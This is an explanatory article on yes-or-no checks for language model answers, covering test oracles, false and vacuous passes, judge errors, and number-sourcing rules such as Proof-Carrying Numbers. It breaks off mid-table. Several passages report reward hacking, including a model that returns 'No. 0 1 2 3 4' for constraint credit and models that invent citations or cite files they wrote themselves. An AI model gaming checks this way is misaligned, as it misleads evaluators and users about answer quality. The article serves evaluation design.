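# Checkable predicates as references for language model answers

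## What a checkable predicate is

A checkable predicate is a yes-or-no condition on a language model's answer that a checker can decide without knowing the correct answer. Examples are "the answer has at most fifty words" and "every figure in the answer appears in the annual report". The checker can be a short program, a second language model or a person. The term comes from logic, where a predicate is an expression that is true or false of a thing.

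Predicates are especially useful for systems that answer from documents. A language model writes by predicting what text comes next, and its false statements read as fluently as its true ones. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, which *Deepchecks* (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2026) breaks into three steps. First, the operator converts a collection of documents into numerical representations and stores them in a database. Then, when a question arrives, a search component picks out the passages that match it best, usually giving each a retrieval score for how well it matches. Finally, the model receives the question and those passages and writes an answer.

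### Judging an answer with and without a reference

In an invented example, a company's annual report gives revenue of $412.0 million for 2024 and $448.3 million for 2025. A user asks by what percentage revenue grew in 2025, and the assistant replies that revenue rose 8.8% to $448.3 million. The reply is correct, since 448.3 divided by 412.0 is 1.088, but 8.8% appears nowhere in the report.

One way to judge this reply is to compare it with a reference answer, a known correct answer written beforehand. The other is to test a condition that any acceptable reply must meet, such as that it contains a percentage or that its dollar figure matches the report.

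Comparing an answer with a reference is often the safer method for short answers, but even then the matching can fail, because "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number but different strings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, cites an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference. For longer prose, the traditional scores BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with the reference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) considers such scores of limited use for retrieval systems, because there is often no single correct answer.

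The larger obstacle is that most questions have no reference answer. People have to write the references, which Gerner and colleagues note is expensive, and an assistant in daily use receives questions that nobody foresaw. A predicate avoids this expense because its author writes it once and the checker can apply it to every later answer.

### From software testing to language models

Software testers met the same difficulty decades earlier. They call a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to William Howden in 1978. Alan Turing had already suggested that developers write assertions, statements about a program that must hold at a given point, and that testers check them. Some programs are written because nobody knows the answer they compute, and for these a tester can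 often write only a partial oracle. For example, a program that violates the equation sin(−x) = −sin(x) computes the sine wrongly, and the tester can see this without a table of sines. The oracle is partial because a program that returns zero for every input also satisfies the equation. In 1998 T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed building tests from such relations, which they called metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out that one relation can serve for any number of automatically generated tests.

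IFEval brought this idea into wide use in language model evaluation. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built 541 prompts around 25 types of "verifiable instructions", such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. A simple deterministic program checks whether a response follows each instruction. GPT-4, then a leading model, followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts. By 2025 the test had become less useful. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, reported scores above 80% from models with as few as two billion parameters and found that most models had overfitted to the 25 templates. They introduced a successor, IFBench, with 58 new constraints.

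Such checks later became a source of training data. *From Instructions to Constraints* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called ACT ("aligning to constraints"). One of its tasks was to label the people and things in a sentence with types from a fixed list of 112. A program doesn't need the right label to reject an answer that is not on the list, or one that says "artist" and omits "person". Wang and colleagues sampled several answers for each of 1,000 unlabelled sentences and trained a model to prefer those that passed. Its performance came close to that of a model trained on the same number of human-labelled sentences.

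### A definition and four kinds

Wang and colleagues define a constraint as a function of the prompt and the response, and the definition extends readily to systems that retrieve documents. Let *x* be the question, *y* the system's output (an answer or an abstention, meaning that the system declines to answer), *D* the documents, and *r* the system's internal record of what it retrieved, how it scored the passages and what it did next. A predicate is then a function

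P(x, y, D, r) → {true, false}

and most predicates use only some of the four inputs. Barr and colleagues add a refinement for test oracles: the function may be partial, with no verdict for some inputs. A condition on the percentage in an answer has nothing to decide when the answer contains no percentage, and the author of the predicate has to say whether such an answer passes, fails or drops out of the count.

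The inputs give a practical way of sorting predicates, because they determine what an operator has to store and hand to the checker.

| What the checker needs | Example of a predicate | Verdict on "Revenue rose 8.8% to $448.3 million" |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | The answer has at most fifty words | Pass |
| The answer and the question | The answer gives growth in the unit the user asked for | Pass |
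| The answer and the documents | Every figure in the answer appears in the report | Fail, because of the 8.8% |
| The system's internal record | The system abstains if its retrieval score is below 0.5 | Depends on the recorded score |

Sourcing rules require every number to come from a named document, so a checker needs the answer and the documents. Threshold abstention requires a system to decline when its confidence in the retrieved material is too low. To check this, a checker needs the system's internal record, because the answer alone doesn't show the confidence score. With a threshold of 0.5, the same sentence about revenue complies if the recorded score was 0.9 and breaks the rule if it was 0.3.

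ACT sorted its checks slightly differently, into three classes. The first covered the response alone. The second covered the prompt and response together, counting any document to be summarised as part of the prompt. The third covered several prompts and responses at once. For example, the events a model lists as happening before some event must not overlap with those it lists as happening after. Such checks also suit an assistant, which should not give two users different figures for the same growth rate, such as 8.8% and 7.9%.

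### What a pass and a fail are evidence of

A condition is necessary for a property if every answer with the property meets the condition. It is sufficient if every answer that meets the condition has the property. "Contains a percentage" is necessary for a correct reply to the growth question as the user put it, but it is not sufficient, because the incorrect reply "revenue rose 14%" also contains a percentage.

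Passing the rule that every figure must appear in the report is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reply to be correct. The correct reply fails because its 8.8% was calculated and doesn't appear in the report. The reply "revenue fell to $412.0 million in 2025" passes but is wrong.

A false pass is an answer that passes the check but lacks the intended property, and a false fail is an answer that fails the check but has that property. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it produces no false passes and complete if it produces no false fails, and observe that oracles cannot in general be both. Whether an answer counts as a false pass or a false fail depends on which property the check's designer intended. The rejected 8.8% is a false fail if the designer wanted to accept any correct answer that the report supports, but rejecting it is right if the designer wanted to accept only figures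 a reader can find in print. Gupta and Joshi make the same point about mathematics, where a correct result reached through flawed steps is a false pass only if the designer cares about the reasoning.

IFEval shows how easily a false fail arises. A user asks for an email that ends with a particular postscript, the model writes the postscript in bold, and the asterisks make a string comparison fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a "loose" score, which also accepts a response if it passes once the program has removed the bold marks, the first line or the last line. They acknowledge that this can also pass a response that exceeds a word limit, because the program may delete enough text to bring it under the limit.

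"False-pass rate" can mean the share of wrong answers that pass, as Gupta and Joshi define it, or the share of passing answers that are wrong. The two can differ widely, and the second matters more to someone who has an answer that passed. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured both for programs written by the small model Qwen3-4B, using each programming problem's few public tests as the check. On the TACO problem set, the tests caught 87.9% of the wrong programs, so the first rate was 12.1%, while the second was 64.5%.

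This is because few of the programs were correct. By these figures, about 62 of every 1,000 programs were correct, and all of them passed. Of the roughly 938 wrong programs, 12.1%, or about 113, also passed, so most of the passing programs were wrong. On another problem set, CodeContests, the tests caught only slightly more of the wrong programs, 91.3%, but just 20.7% of the passing programs were wrong. How likely a passing answer is to be correct therefore depends on what share of the answers were correct before checking.

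A fail is stronger evidence that an answer is wrong than a pass is that it is right, provided that the condition is necessary and the checker applies it exactly. Xu and colleagues call this asymmetry one-sided verifiability. For example, a program that fails a valid test must be wrong. When a language model instead checked its own mathematics for errors, 95.8% of the solutions it rejected were wrong, so about one rejection in 24 was a false fail.

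One way to try to close the gap is to add necessary conditions until together they are sufficient. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses this approach. A model writes a list of yes-or-no requirements for each instruction, and a response is acceptable if and only if it meets them all. In early training runs, the model being trained sometimes produced an overview of the response instead of the response itself. The remedy was to add a requirement to every list that the response address the request directly.

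Where a system may abstain, errors among its answers are only half of the account, because it can avoid every error by never answering. Two measures keep both halves in view. Coverage is the share of questions that get an answer, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. With *C* correct answers and *E* wrong ones to *N* questions, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) sets them out,

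coverage = (C + E) / N  and  selective risk = E / (C + E).

An assistant that answers 150 of 200 questions and gets 12 of them wrong has a coverage of 75% and a selective risk of 8%. One that always abstains has zero coverage and an undefined selective risk, yet it satisfies any rule that only specifies when to abstain.

### Scoring, blocking and rewarding

The same predicate can serve three purposes, and a false pass does different damage in each.

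The first use of a checkable predicate is to score a test, as IFEval and IFBench do. False passes inflate the score. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, give an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the model was asked an IFBench question with no constraint attached, it gave an explanation that a panel of three language models rated 9.33 out of 10. When the response also had to contain exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and IFBench gave it full credit. Among the frontier models they compared, those with higher constraint scores tended to give worse answers to the underlying request.

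A predicate can also block an answer before release. *PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) describes developers who attach assertions to the end of a chain of model calls, so that the system tries again whenever one fails. Its dataset pairs 2,087 prompt templates with 12,623 criteria of this kind. For a prompt that summarises a financial table, one criterion limits the summary to five highlights. In this use, a false pass lets a bad answer reach the reader, while a false fail causes an unnecessary retry or the loss of a good answer. A filter that rejects every figure absent from the report would withhold the correct reply about revenue, however often the system tried.

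The third use is to reward a model during training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards samples several responses to a prompt, checks each, and makes those that pass more likely. It works well on what the checker tests. Pyatkin and colleagues used it to raise one model's IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Yoon and colleagues saw the same pattern across five model configurations. The average constraint score rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, while average answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

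False passes are more dangerous in training than in a test score because training makes them more frequent. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random checker errors mostly slow learning, whereas errors that a model can learn to trigger may ruin it. In one controlled experiment they cite, a checker wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. Xu and colleagues address false passes by training only on the fails. Their method makes failed responses less likely and treats a pass as an answer of unknown quality. Across five benchmarks in code, logic and mathematics, Qwen3-4B trained this way solved 52.9% of problems in at least one of 16 attempts, against 48.9% with a standard method that also rewarded passes.

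## Turning a requirement into a test a program can run

A requirement such as "answers must be well sourced" is too vague for a program to apply. It does not specify which statements need a source, which documents count as sources, or how many lapses an answer may contain. To turn it into a predicate, its author must decide which unit receives a verdict, which units the rule covers, what evidence is admissible, how the evidence must relate to the unit, what exceptions apply, what verdict to give when the checker cannot decide, and what happens after a failure.

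### The parts of a rule

A test can check the whole answer at once, or each sentence, claim or number separately. Smaller units make a failure easier to locate. If only the 8.8% fails in "Revenue rose 8.8% to $448.3 million", a single verdict on the sentence wouldn't show which number was the problem. Numbers are also convenient because a program can find most of them. The test's author then has to specify which numbers the rule covers, such as whether it includes "two million" as well as "2,000,000".

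The test might accept any document in the collection as evidence, or only the document that the answer cites for that number. A weak test requires only that the number appear somewhere in the document, while a strong one requires that the document give that number for the same quantity and year. Even the weak test needs a rule for when two written numbers match.

The rule needs exceptions because "every number" taken literally includes the "1." at the start of a list item. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, encountered this problem in a benchmark whose number-finding program counted list markers as integers. But each exception also leaves some numbers unchecked. If the rule exempted all numbers repeated from the question, and a user asked whether revenue was $500 million, the reply "yes, $500 million" would go unchecked. Exempting only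 years that appear in the question is safer.

A checker sometimes cannot reach a verdict, for example because a scanned page is illegible, and forcing a yes or no then produces arbitrary results. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality benchmarks, let its grading model answer "unknown" when it could not determine whether a response agreed with the reference answer, and found that this improved the grader's accuracy. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of constraint following in conversations, separately counts replies from which no verdict could be extracted. An operator who blocks answers that fail a check may treat undecided cases as failures, but a test report should list the two separately.

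With these choices made, the sourcing rule requires every number in the answer, except list markers and years repeated from the question, to appear in the document the answer cites for it. The threshold rule requires the system to abstain if the highest retrieval score for a question is below the threshold.

| Part | Sourcing rule | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A number | The system's output for one question |
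| Units covered | All numbers in the answer, in digits or words | All questions about the documents |
| Evidence | The document named for that number | The recorded retrieval scores and the output's status |
| Relation | The number appears in the document | A highest score below the threshold goes with an abstention |
| Exceptions | List markers; years repeated from the question | None |
| Undecided | The document is unreadable | The record contains no score |
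| After a failure | Retry once, pointing out the number; then abstain | Replace the answer with an abstention |

In pseudocode, the two rules are:

```
sourcing_rule(question, answer, documents):
    undecided = false
    for each number n in answer:
        if n is a list marker or a year repeated from question:
            skip n
        d = the document that answer names for n
        if there is no such d in documents: return FAIL
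        if d is unreadable: undecided = true
        else if n does not appear in d: return FAIL
    if undecided: return UNDECIDED
    return PASS

threshold_rule(output, record, threshold):
    if record has no retrieval score: return UNDECIDED
    if highest score in record >= threshold: return PASS
    if output is an abstention: return PASS
    return FAIL
```

The sourcing rule has to check for unsupported numbers before undecided ones, because one unsupported number fails the answer no matter what is later found about the others.

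### Answers that pass because there is nothing to check

Suppose an assistant is asked for the company's 2025 revenue and replies, "Revenue was strong in 2025." The only number in the reply is a year, which the program skips, so the reply passes. "I can't help with that" also passes, because it contains no numbers. Engineers call such a pass vacuous, since in logic a statement of the form "every A is B" is true when there are no As.

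The problem is familiar from hardware verification, where a program checks a model of a circuit against a formal specification. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* gives the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which holds vacuously in a system that never sends requests. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes an estimate by Beer and colleagues that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design, and that such passes always point to a real problem.

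Verification tools detect many of these cases by replacing part of the specification with "false" and running the check again. If the specification still holds, that part made no difference. The same method works on the sourcing rule. If the program is changed so that every number it checks fails, any answer that still passes contained no number to check. It is simpler to record, beside each verdict, how many numbers the program checked. Operators have to build this in themselves because, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), no automatic vacuity detection exists for the hand-written checks that developers place around AI agents. The threshold rule needs a similar count, because it passes every output that scores high enough and so doesn't distinguish between most answers if the threshold is very low.

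Models do pass tests with responses that have no useful content. One instruction in Vasileva's benchmark asks for an exact number of code blocks, and in 82.4% of the responses that passed, the model had written the opening and closing marks with nothing between them. Vague prose can also pass a test without answering the request. *The FACTS Leaderboard* describes a user who asks for the main reasons why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this answer, so the benchmark has two language models judge whether each response addresses the request, and it counts those that don't as inaccurate.

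The sourcing rule needs a similar additional rule. Requiring at least one number would reject "Revenue was strong", but it would accept "The report has 96 pages" and reject an honest statement that the report lacks the figure the user asked for. Requiring that specific figure would reject the page count, but it would still reject the honest statement. A rule that avoids both problems requires the system either to state the figure or to abstain explicitly.

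```
companion_rule(question, output):
    if output.status is "abstained": return PASS
    if output states the figure asked for: return PASS
    return FAIL
```

"Explicitly" here means that the system sets a status field, so the program doesn't have to guess whether a sentence like "results were mixed" is an evasion or an abstention. Assuming each figure comes with a reference to the annual report, the two rules together treat replies about 2025 revenue as follows.

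| Reply | Sourcing rule | Companion rule |
|---|---|---|
| "$448.3 million" | Pass | Pass |
| "$512.0 million" | Fail | Pass |
| "Revenue was strong" | Pass | Fail |
| "I could not find the figure", status "abstained" | Pass | Pass |
| "$412.0 million" | Pass | Pass |

The last reply gives the revenue for 2024, and catching that error requires a rule that ties the number more closely to its source. A system that always abstains also passes both rules, so the pass rate should be reported together with coverage.

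### Dividing the work between code and judges

A program can generally check conditions on characters, counts, formats and recorded values, such as the status field in the companion rule. A language model or a person usually has to judge conditions on meaning, such as whether a reply "states the figure asked for".

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* used a large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to write checklists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations. For each item, a prompt allowed the model to write a checking program only if the program would be exact, and described deferring to a human expert 95% of the time as the safest course. The item "Does the generated text contain any Arabic?" became a program that looks for Arabic characters. An item about whether a curriculum included two mid-term exams and a final did not become a program, because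 a response can express that in many ways.

The large model also scored every item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. If an item had a program, they averaged the program's result, 0 or 100, with the model's score. This let each method compensate for what the other missed. In one example, a garbled translation into Spanish got 100 from the program and 0 from the model. Averaging suits training, which only needs to rank two responses. It would be a poor way to block answers, because a response that certainly broke an exact rule could still score 50.

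To train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers sampled two responses to each instruction, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on some checklist item, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring response. The model improved on all five benchmarks. On FollowBench, the share of responses meeting every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%, and on InFoBench the share of requirements met rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. Training with the same 72-billion-parameter judge but no checklists lowered the FollowBench figure to 70.3%, so the gain did not come just from using a large model as teacher.

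The evidence for including programs is more mixed. Judges alone scored 73.8% on FollowBench and programs alone scored 73.6%, both lower than the two together. But when the researchers started from a version of the model without instruction training, leaving out the programs raised the result from 51.7% to 55.3%.

Generating responses of varying quality and then listing the ways they could fail also worked better than asking a model directly for a checklist. In a manual review, items from this method scored 90 for covering one aspect each, against 68 for the direct method. A person writing rules can do the same by collecting bad answers and then writing down what is wrong with each.

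Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, tested the division of labour more directly. Of the 820 pieces of writing in their benchmark, 429 break at least one constraint in their instructions and 391 break none. All the methods below used GPT-4.1.

| Method | False passes (of 429) | False fails (of 391) |
|---|---|---|
| One judgement on the whole instruction | 347 | 2 |
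| The same, with an optimised step-by-step prompt | 41 | 173 |
| One judgement per constraint, combined by a logic program | 81 | 49 |
| Code for countable constraints, judgements for the rest | 23 | 18 |

The optimised prompt mostly replaced false passes with false fails. Splitting the instruction into separate constraints reduced total errors, and checking with code reduced them further, partly because GPT-4.1 tended to estimate word counts instead of counting. The benchmark somewhat favours code, since a program can check eight of its ten constraint types.

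Sorting the constraints can cause errors. The small model GPT-4o-mini put at least one constraint in the wrong class in 508 of the 820 instructions. For instance, it tested whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education". With this model, the full method did worse than a single judgement. The 23 false passes in the table occurred because GPT-4.1 altered the text while copying it into the checking program. A program that reads the stored answer directly avoids this problem.

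A program can consistently give the wrong verdict. Vasileva audited the programs in an earlier version of the benchmark and disputed 5,733 of the 55,962 failures they reported, about 10%. Most of the disputed failures came from notes that models added to their answers. For example, a model would write an essay without the letter "j", then fail because it added "Note: I avoided the letter 'j'".

Code cannot check some conditions. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses programs for formatting, vocabulary and syntax but gives semantic and legal constraints to GPT-4o-mini, which scores compliance from 1 to 10. Agreement with human annotators was 0.82. Such a score becomes a predicate only when someone sets a minimum passing score, which should be stated in the written rule.

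### How judge models err on explicit constraints

A judge can have high overall accuracy and still rarely notice violations. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as judges of 653 constraints, each with a human label of "yes", "partial" or "no". Some models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made eleven configurations. The most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human label 85.8% of the time. But 555 of the labels were "yes", so a program that always answered "yes" would be right 85.0% of the time, more often than eight of the eleven configurations.

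The judges were best at recognising satisfied constraints, worse at violations and worst at partial compliance, which they labelled "yes" more often than "partial". If a rule uses these labels to block answers, such errors let through answers that should have been blocked. *The FACTS Leaderboard* found a similar weakness when it compared judges with human ratings of 320 responses. Its two chosen judges had F1 scores of about 85 and 80 out of 100 on responses that the documents supported, but 46 and 50 on unsupported ones. F1 combines the share of cases a judge finds with the share of its findings that are right.

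A judge can also give different verdicts on the same case. Lee and colleagues put each case to the same judge five times with some randomness in its output. The share of constraints whose verdict changed at least once ranged from 2.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning to 35.4% for the small model Llama 3.2 3B. Turning on reasoning made every model's performance more balanced across the three labels, but it raised Haiku's share of changed verdicts to 14.1%. Changes that should make no difference, such as reordering the list of constraints, altered between 3% and 11% of verdicts. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, since a judge that always answered "yes" would be consistent too.

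### The arithmetic of joint requirements

The sourcing rule fails an answer if any of its numbers fails. If each number passes with probability *p*, and the numbers pass or fail independently, an answer with *n* numbers passes with probability

P(all pass) = pⁿ.

If each number independently passes the check with probability *p* = 0.98, an answer with *n* = 20 numbers passes with probability 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67, so about a third of such answers are rejected. For 95% of them to pass, each number would have to pass with probability 0.95^(1/20), or about 99.7%. The checker's errors accumulate in the same way. If it wrongly rejects 2% of correct numbers, it rejects about a third of twenty-number answers in which every number is correct.

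The failures may not be independent, so if each answer contains 20 numbers and 2% of all numbers fail, anywhere from 60% to 98% of answers could pass. The pass rate would be near 98% if the failures all fell in the same few answers, for example because the search component had retrieved last year's report, and 60% if no two failures fell in the same answer.

Answers without numbers raise the per-answer pass rate because they pass vacuously. Suppose that 50 of 100 answers contain twenty numbers each and the other 50 contain none. At the same 98% pass rate per number, about 33 of the first group pass, as do all 50 of the second. The operator could truthfully report a pass rate of 98% per number, 83% per answer, or 67% per answer that contains a number. A report should give the per-claim rate, the per-answer rate, and the number of answers that had nothing to check.

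Vasileva measured the gap between the two rates. The benchmark gives a model a topic and one to twelve constraints drawn from 36 types. A program removes contradictory combinations beforehand. A prompt might ask for an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e". Fifteen models answered 4,527 prompts each, and programs made all 369,753 checks.

The average pass rate for a single constraint fell gradually as prompts included more constraints, closely following 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1) for *k* constraints. The share of responses that met every constraint fell much faster. With eight constraints, models met any given one about 41% of the time on average but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, met every constraint less than half the time once there were seven, and twelve of the fifteen models fell below half at three or fewer.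 Limits on response length caused part of the decline. Raising the limit moved the point where DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below half from three constraints to five.

Failures on different constraints were only weakly correlated, at 0.067 on average on a scale where 1 means that two constraints always fail together. The exceptions were mostly constraints on the same feature, such as two that both require a certain number of sentences. Even so, raising the pooled average to the eighth power (0.41⁸) gives a complete-pass rate of less than 0.1%, far below the observed 5.7%. The average mixes strong models with weak ones and easy constraints with hard ones, while complete passes come mostly from strong models on easy constraints. An operator should therefore measure the per-answer rate directly instead of calculating it from the average.

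Retrying after a failure helps less than it would if attempts were independent. Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt met all the constraints. Independent attempts would have raised the success rate by 51 to 54 percentage points at its peak, but the actual gain was 22 to 24 points. The five texts were almost always different, yet they tended to fail on the same prompts.

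Telling the model what went wrong helps it correct its answer. Su and colleagues tested this on nine instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow. The model corrected all nine in fewer than five rounds when told which constraint it had violated, but three were still wrong after fifteen rounds when it was told only that the output had failed. Each retry also gives a wrong answer another chance to pass the checker. If a checker passes 5% of wrong answers, independently each time, a model that is always wrong has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, so a rule that allows retries should also limit them.

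## Requiring every number to come from a named document

Before a program can apply the sourcing rule, its author has to decide what counts as a number, how precisely an answer must name its source, and when two written figures match. Calculated figures, such as the 8.8% growth rate, need separate treatment.

### What counts as a number

*Nomad* (2026), which describes a system that writes long reports from many sources, defines a number as a sequence of digits, optionally with a minus sign, a currency symbol, commas, a decimal point or a suffix such as "K", "million" or "%". A short search pattern can find everything that fits this definition. Applied literally, the definition also covers digits that state no quantity, such as the 10 in "Form 10-K", and misses "two million" and "doubled".

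Digits that state no quantity can cause false failures. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs experiments, writes papers about them and checks the numbers in each paper against its experiment log. The checker failed 12 of 639 numbers, mostly because it misread the text. It took the memory size in "80GB GPU" for an experimental result, and it read the subscript *k* − 1 in a formula as the number −1.0.

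Numbers written as words are a more serious gap, because they let false statements through. If a user asks about 2025 and the assistant replies "Revenue doubled in 2025", a checker that reads only digits finds only the year, which is exempt. An operator can instruct the model to write every quantity in digits, and can reject answers that contain words such as "doubled", "halved" or "dozen". The word list needs exceptions, since "third" is a quantity in "a third of revenue" but a label in "the third quarter".

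The following conventions would cover most cases.

| Text in the answer | Treatment |
|---|---|
| "$448.3 million" | One number, with its currency and scale |
| "31 December 2025" | One date, which must match exactly |
| "2." at the start of a line | List marker, skipped |
| "Form 10-K", "Note 7" | Label, skipped |
| "two million" | Converted to 2,000,000 |
| "one of the reasons" | Not a quantity, skipped |
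| "revenue doubled" | Calculated ratio of 2 |
| "a third of revenue" | Calculated share of 33.3%, with a stated tolerance |

### How precisely to name the source

A citation must identify one fixed text. "The annual report" is ambiguous if the collection holds reports for several years, or an original and an amended version, so each document needs its own identifier and version number. The checker should also confirm that each cited identifier exists, because models sometimes invent them. *VERITYGATE* (2026) found one invented identifier in 150 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six in 150 answers from GPT-4o-mini. After one round of repair, the counts were zero and four.

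Page numbers also need a counting convention. FinanceBench, a benchmark of questions about company filings, gives the page number of the evidence for each answer. Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026) located 187 of these pages in the PDF files and found every one a page later than stated, because the benchmark counts from zero. A checker that counted from one would search the wrong page every time.

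A model must not be able to create its own evidence. *Vibe-Trading* (2026), which describes a system for AI trading agents, excludes as evidence any file the model has written or edited, even if the contents match a file from the trading engine. Otherwise, a model could save a wrong figure to a file and then cite the file.

How much text a citation covers strongly affects what the check can catch. Tesseract Academy, a consultancy, measured this in its own study of FinanceBench's public release, which includes 2,400 answers from sixteen model configurations of 2023. People had labelled each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. Of the 2,400 answers, 1,617 gave a figure, and 31.2% of those were incorrect. A program looked for each figure first on the evidence page and then anywhere in the filing, and flagged the answer if the figure was absent.

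| | Evidence page | Whole filing |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct numbers in the text (median) | 69 | 1,270 |
| Share of all answers flagged | 39.5% | 4.1% |
| Share of wrong answers flagged | 57.4% | 3.6% |
| Share of flagged answers that were wrong | 45.5% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of the answers released | 78.0% | 68.6% |

Releasing every answer would have given an accuracy of 68.8%. Checking against the page raised accuracy by about nine percentage points and reduced coverage to 60.5%, while checking against the whole filing slightly lowered accuracy. A filing contains so many numbers that a wrong figure usually matches one of them by coincidence. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) points out that checking only whether a number appears in the source also passes any real number that the answer attaches to the wrong thing.

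Even the page check made many mistakes. By these figures, it flagged about 638 answers, of which about 348 were correct, and released about 215 wrong ones. It flagged many of the correct answers because their numbers were calculated. Of the 51 reference answers that were numbers, 32 were ratios, averages or other derived figures that did not appear in the evidence.

FinanceBench also supplied the checker with the correct evidence page for each question. In daily use, an operator has only the page that the model cites or the search component retrieves, so a model that copies a figure from the wrong page and cites that page would pass. The 57.4% is therefore probably optimistic for a working system. Tesseract Academy says its code is public, but a web search did not find the repository, so the results rest on the consultancy's own account.

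Searching only the citations near a number can penalise a report that cites a source once and later repeats the figure without the citation. *Nomad* therefore searches the nearby citations first and, if the number isn't there, every citation in the report. It labels numbers found only in the wider search so an operator can count them separately.

### Linking each number to a record

Even on a page with 69 numbers, a number in the answer can match one by coincidence. If the data are already in a table or database, the answer can point to a single value instead of the whole page.

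*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SymGen, an early method of this kind. The model receives the data with a name for each field and writes a placeholder wherever a value belongs. A program then fills in the values, so the model cannot miscopy their digits. For the revenue question, the model might write "Revenue rose to $[revenue_2025] million", and the program would replace the placeholder with 448.3.

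In summaries of 20 basketball games, more than 99% of the placeholders from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pointed to the right field. For comparison, a program searched the finished text for each value in the data and linked any match to that value's field. Only 35% and 46% of its links were right, because several fields can hold the same value.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to judge whether summaries agreed with the data. When the numbers in the summaries linked to their fields in the data, people took 20% less time and felt 5% more confident, but they were no more likely to notice an error.

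With SymGen, a model can still write digits directly, choose the wrong placeholder, or put a correct value in a false sentence. Placeholders also made the task harder for weaker models. On 32 finance questions, GPT-3.5 gave 30 acceptable answers without placeholders and 21 with them, while GPT-4 gave 30 and 28.

In Proof-Carrying Numbers, a protocol from the World Bank, the model writes the number itself and a program checks it before display. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, defines a record for each value, called a claim:

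c = ⟨claim_id, indicator, entity, time, v\*, u, m⟩

Here v\* is the reference value, u is its unit, and m holds further information such as the version of the dataset. The record for the company's 2025 revenue might be:

```
claim_id:   r25
indicator:  revenue
entity:     Example Corp
time:       2025
value:      448.3
unit:       million US dollars
metadata:   annual report 2025, version 1
```

When a user asks a question, a search component returns the relevant records. The model writes its answer and encloses each number in a tag that gives the identifier of a record:

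```
Revenue rose to $<claim id="r25">448.3</claim> million.
```

A program called the verifier looks up the record and compares the two values under a declared matching policy. The interface then shows the number in one of three states.

| State | Condition | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The number matches the record named in its tag | A mark, with details of the source |
| Bare | The number has no tag | No mark |
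| Flagged | The number has a tag, but the check fails | A warning |

The verifier runs in the software that displays the answer, so the model cannot award the mark. If the model writes "verified" beside a number, the verifier treats the word as ordinary text. A tick typed by the model could still mislead a reader, so the interface should remove it or use a mark that text cannot imitate. The tag may also name a matching policy, and an application should prevent the model from selecting a looser one.

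Solatorio calls the protocol fail-closed, meaning that a number receives no mark unless it passes the check, but unverified numbers stay on the screen. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a stricter design for AI agents that write up experiments, in which a program replaces any unsupported value in a results table with dashes. Leaving unverified numbers visible keeps both correct calculations, such as 8.8%, and invented figures, while replacing them with dashes removes both.

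Proof-Carrying Numbers depends on the model to supply the tags, and even an accurate number remains bare if the model omits its tag. Solatorio reports that models tagged a "reasonable" share of numbers in early experiments and calls for further empirical work. To enforce the sourcing rule through this protocol, an operator would have to fail any answer that contains a flagged number, or a bare number that no exception covers.

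The repository for the World Bank's *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* contains the verifier in TypeScript and Python, along with a sample chat application. According to the World Bank's *The problem PCN addresses*, developers can set a policy for each claim, so they can treat "about 3%" differently from "3.0%".

### When two figures match

Proof-Carrying Numbers has four matching modes. Let v be the displayed number, converted to the record's unit, and v\* the value in the record.

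| Mode | Condition for a match |
|---|---|
| Exact | v = v\* |
| Rounded to *d* decimals | round_d(v) = round_d(v\*) |
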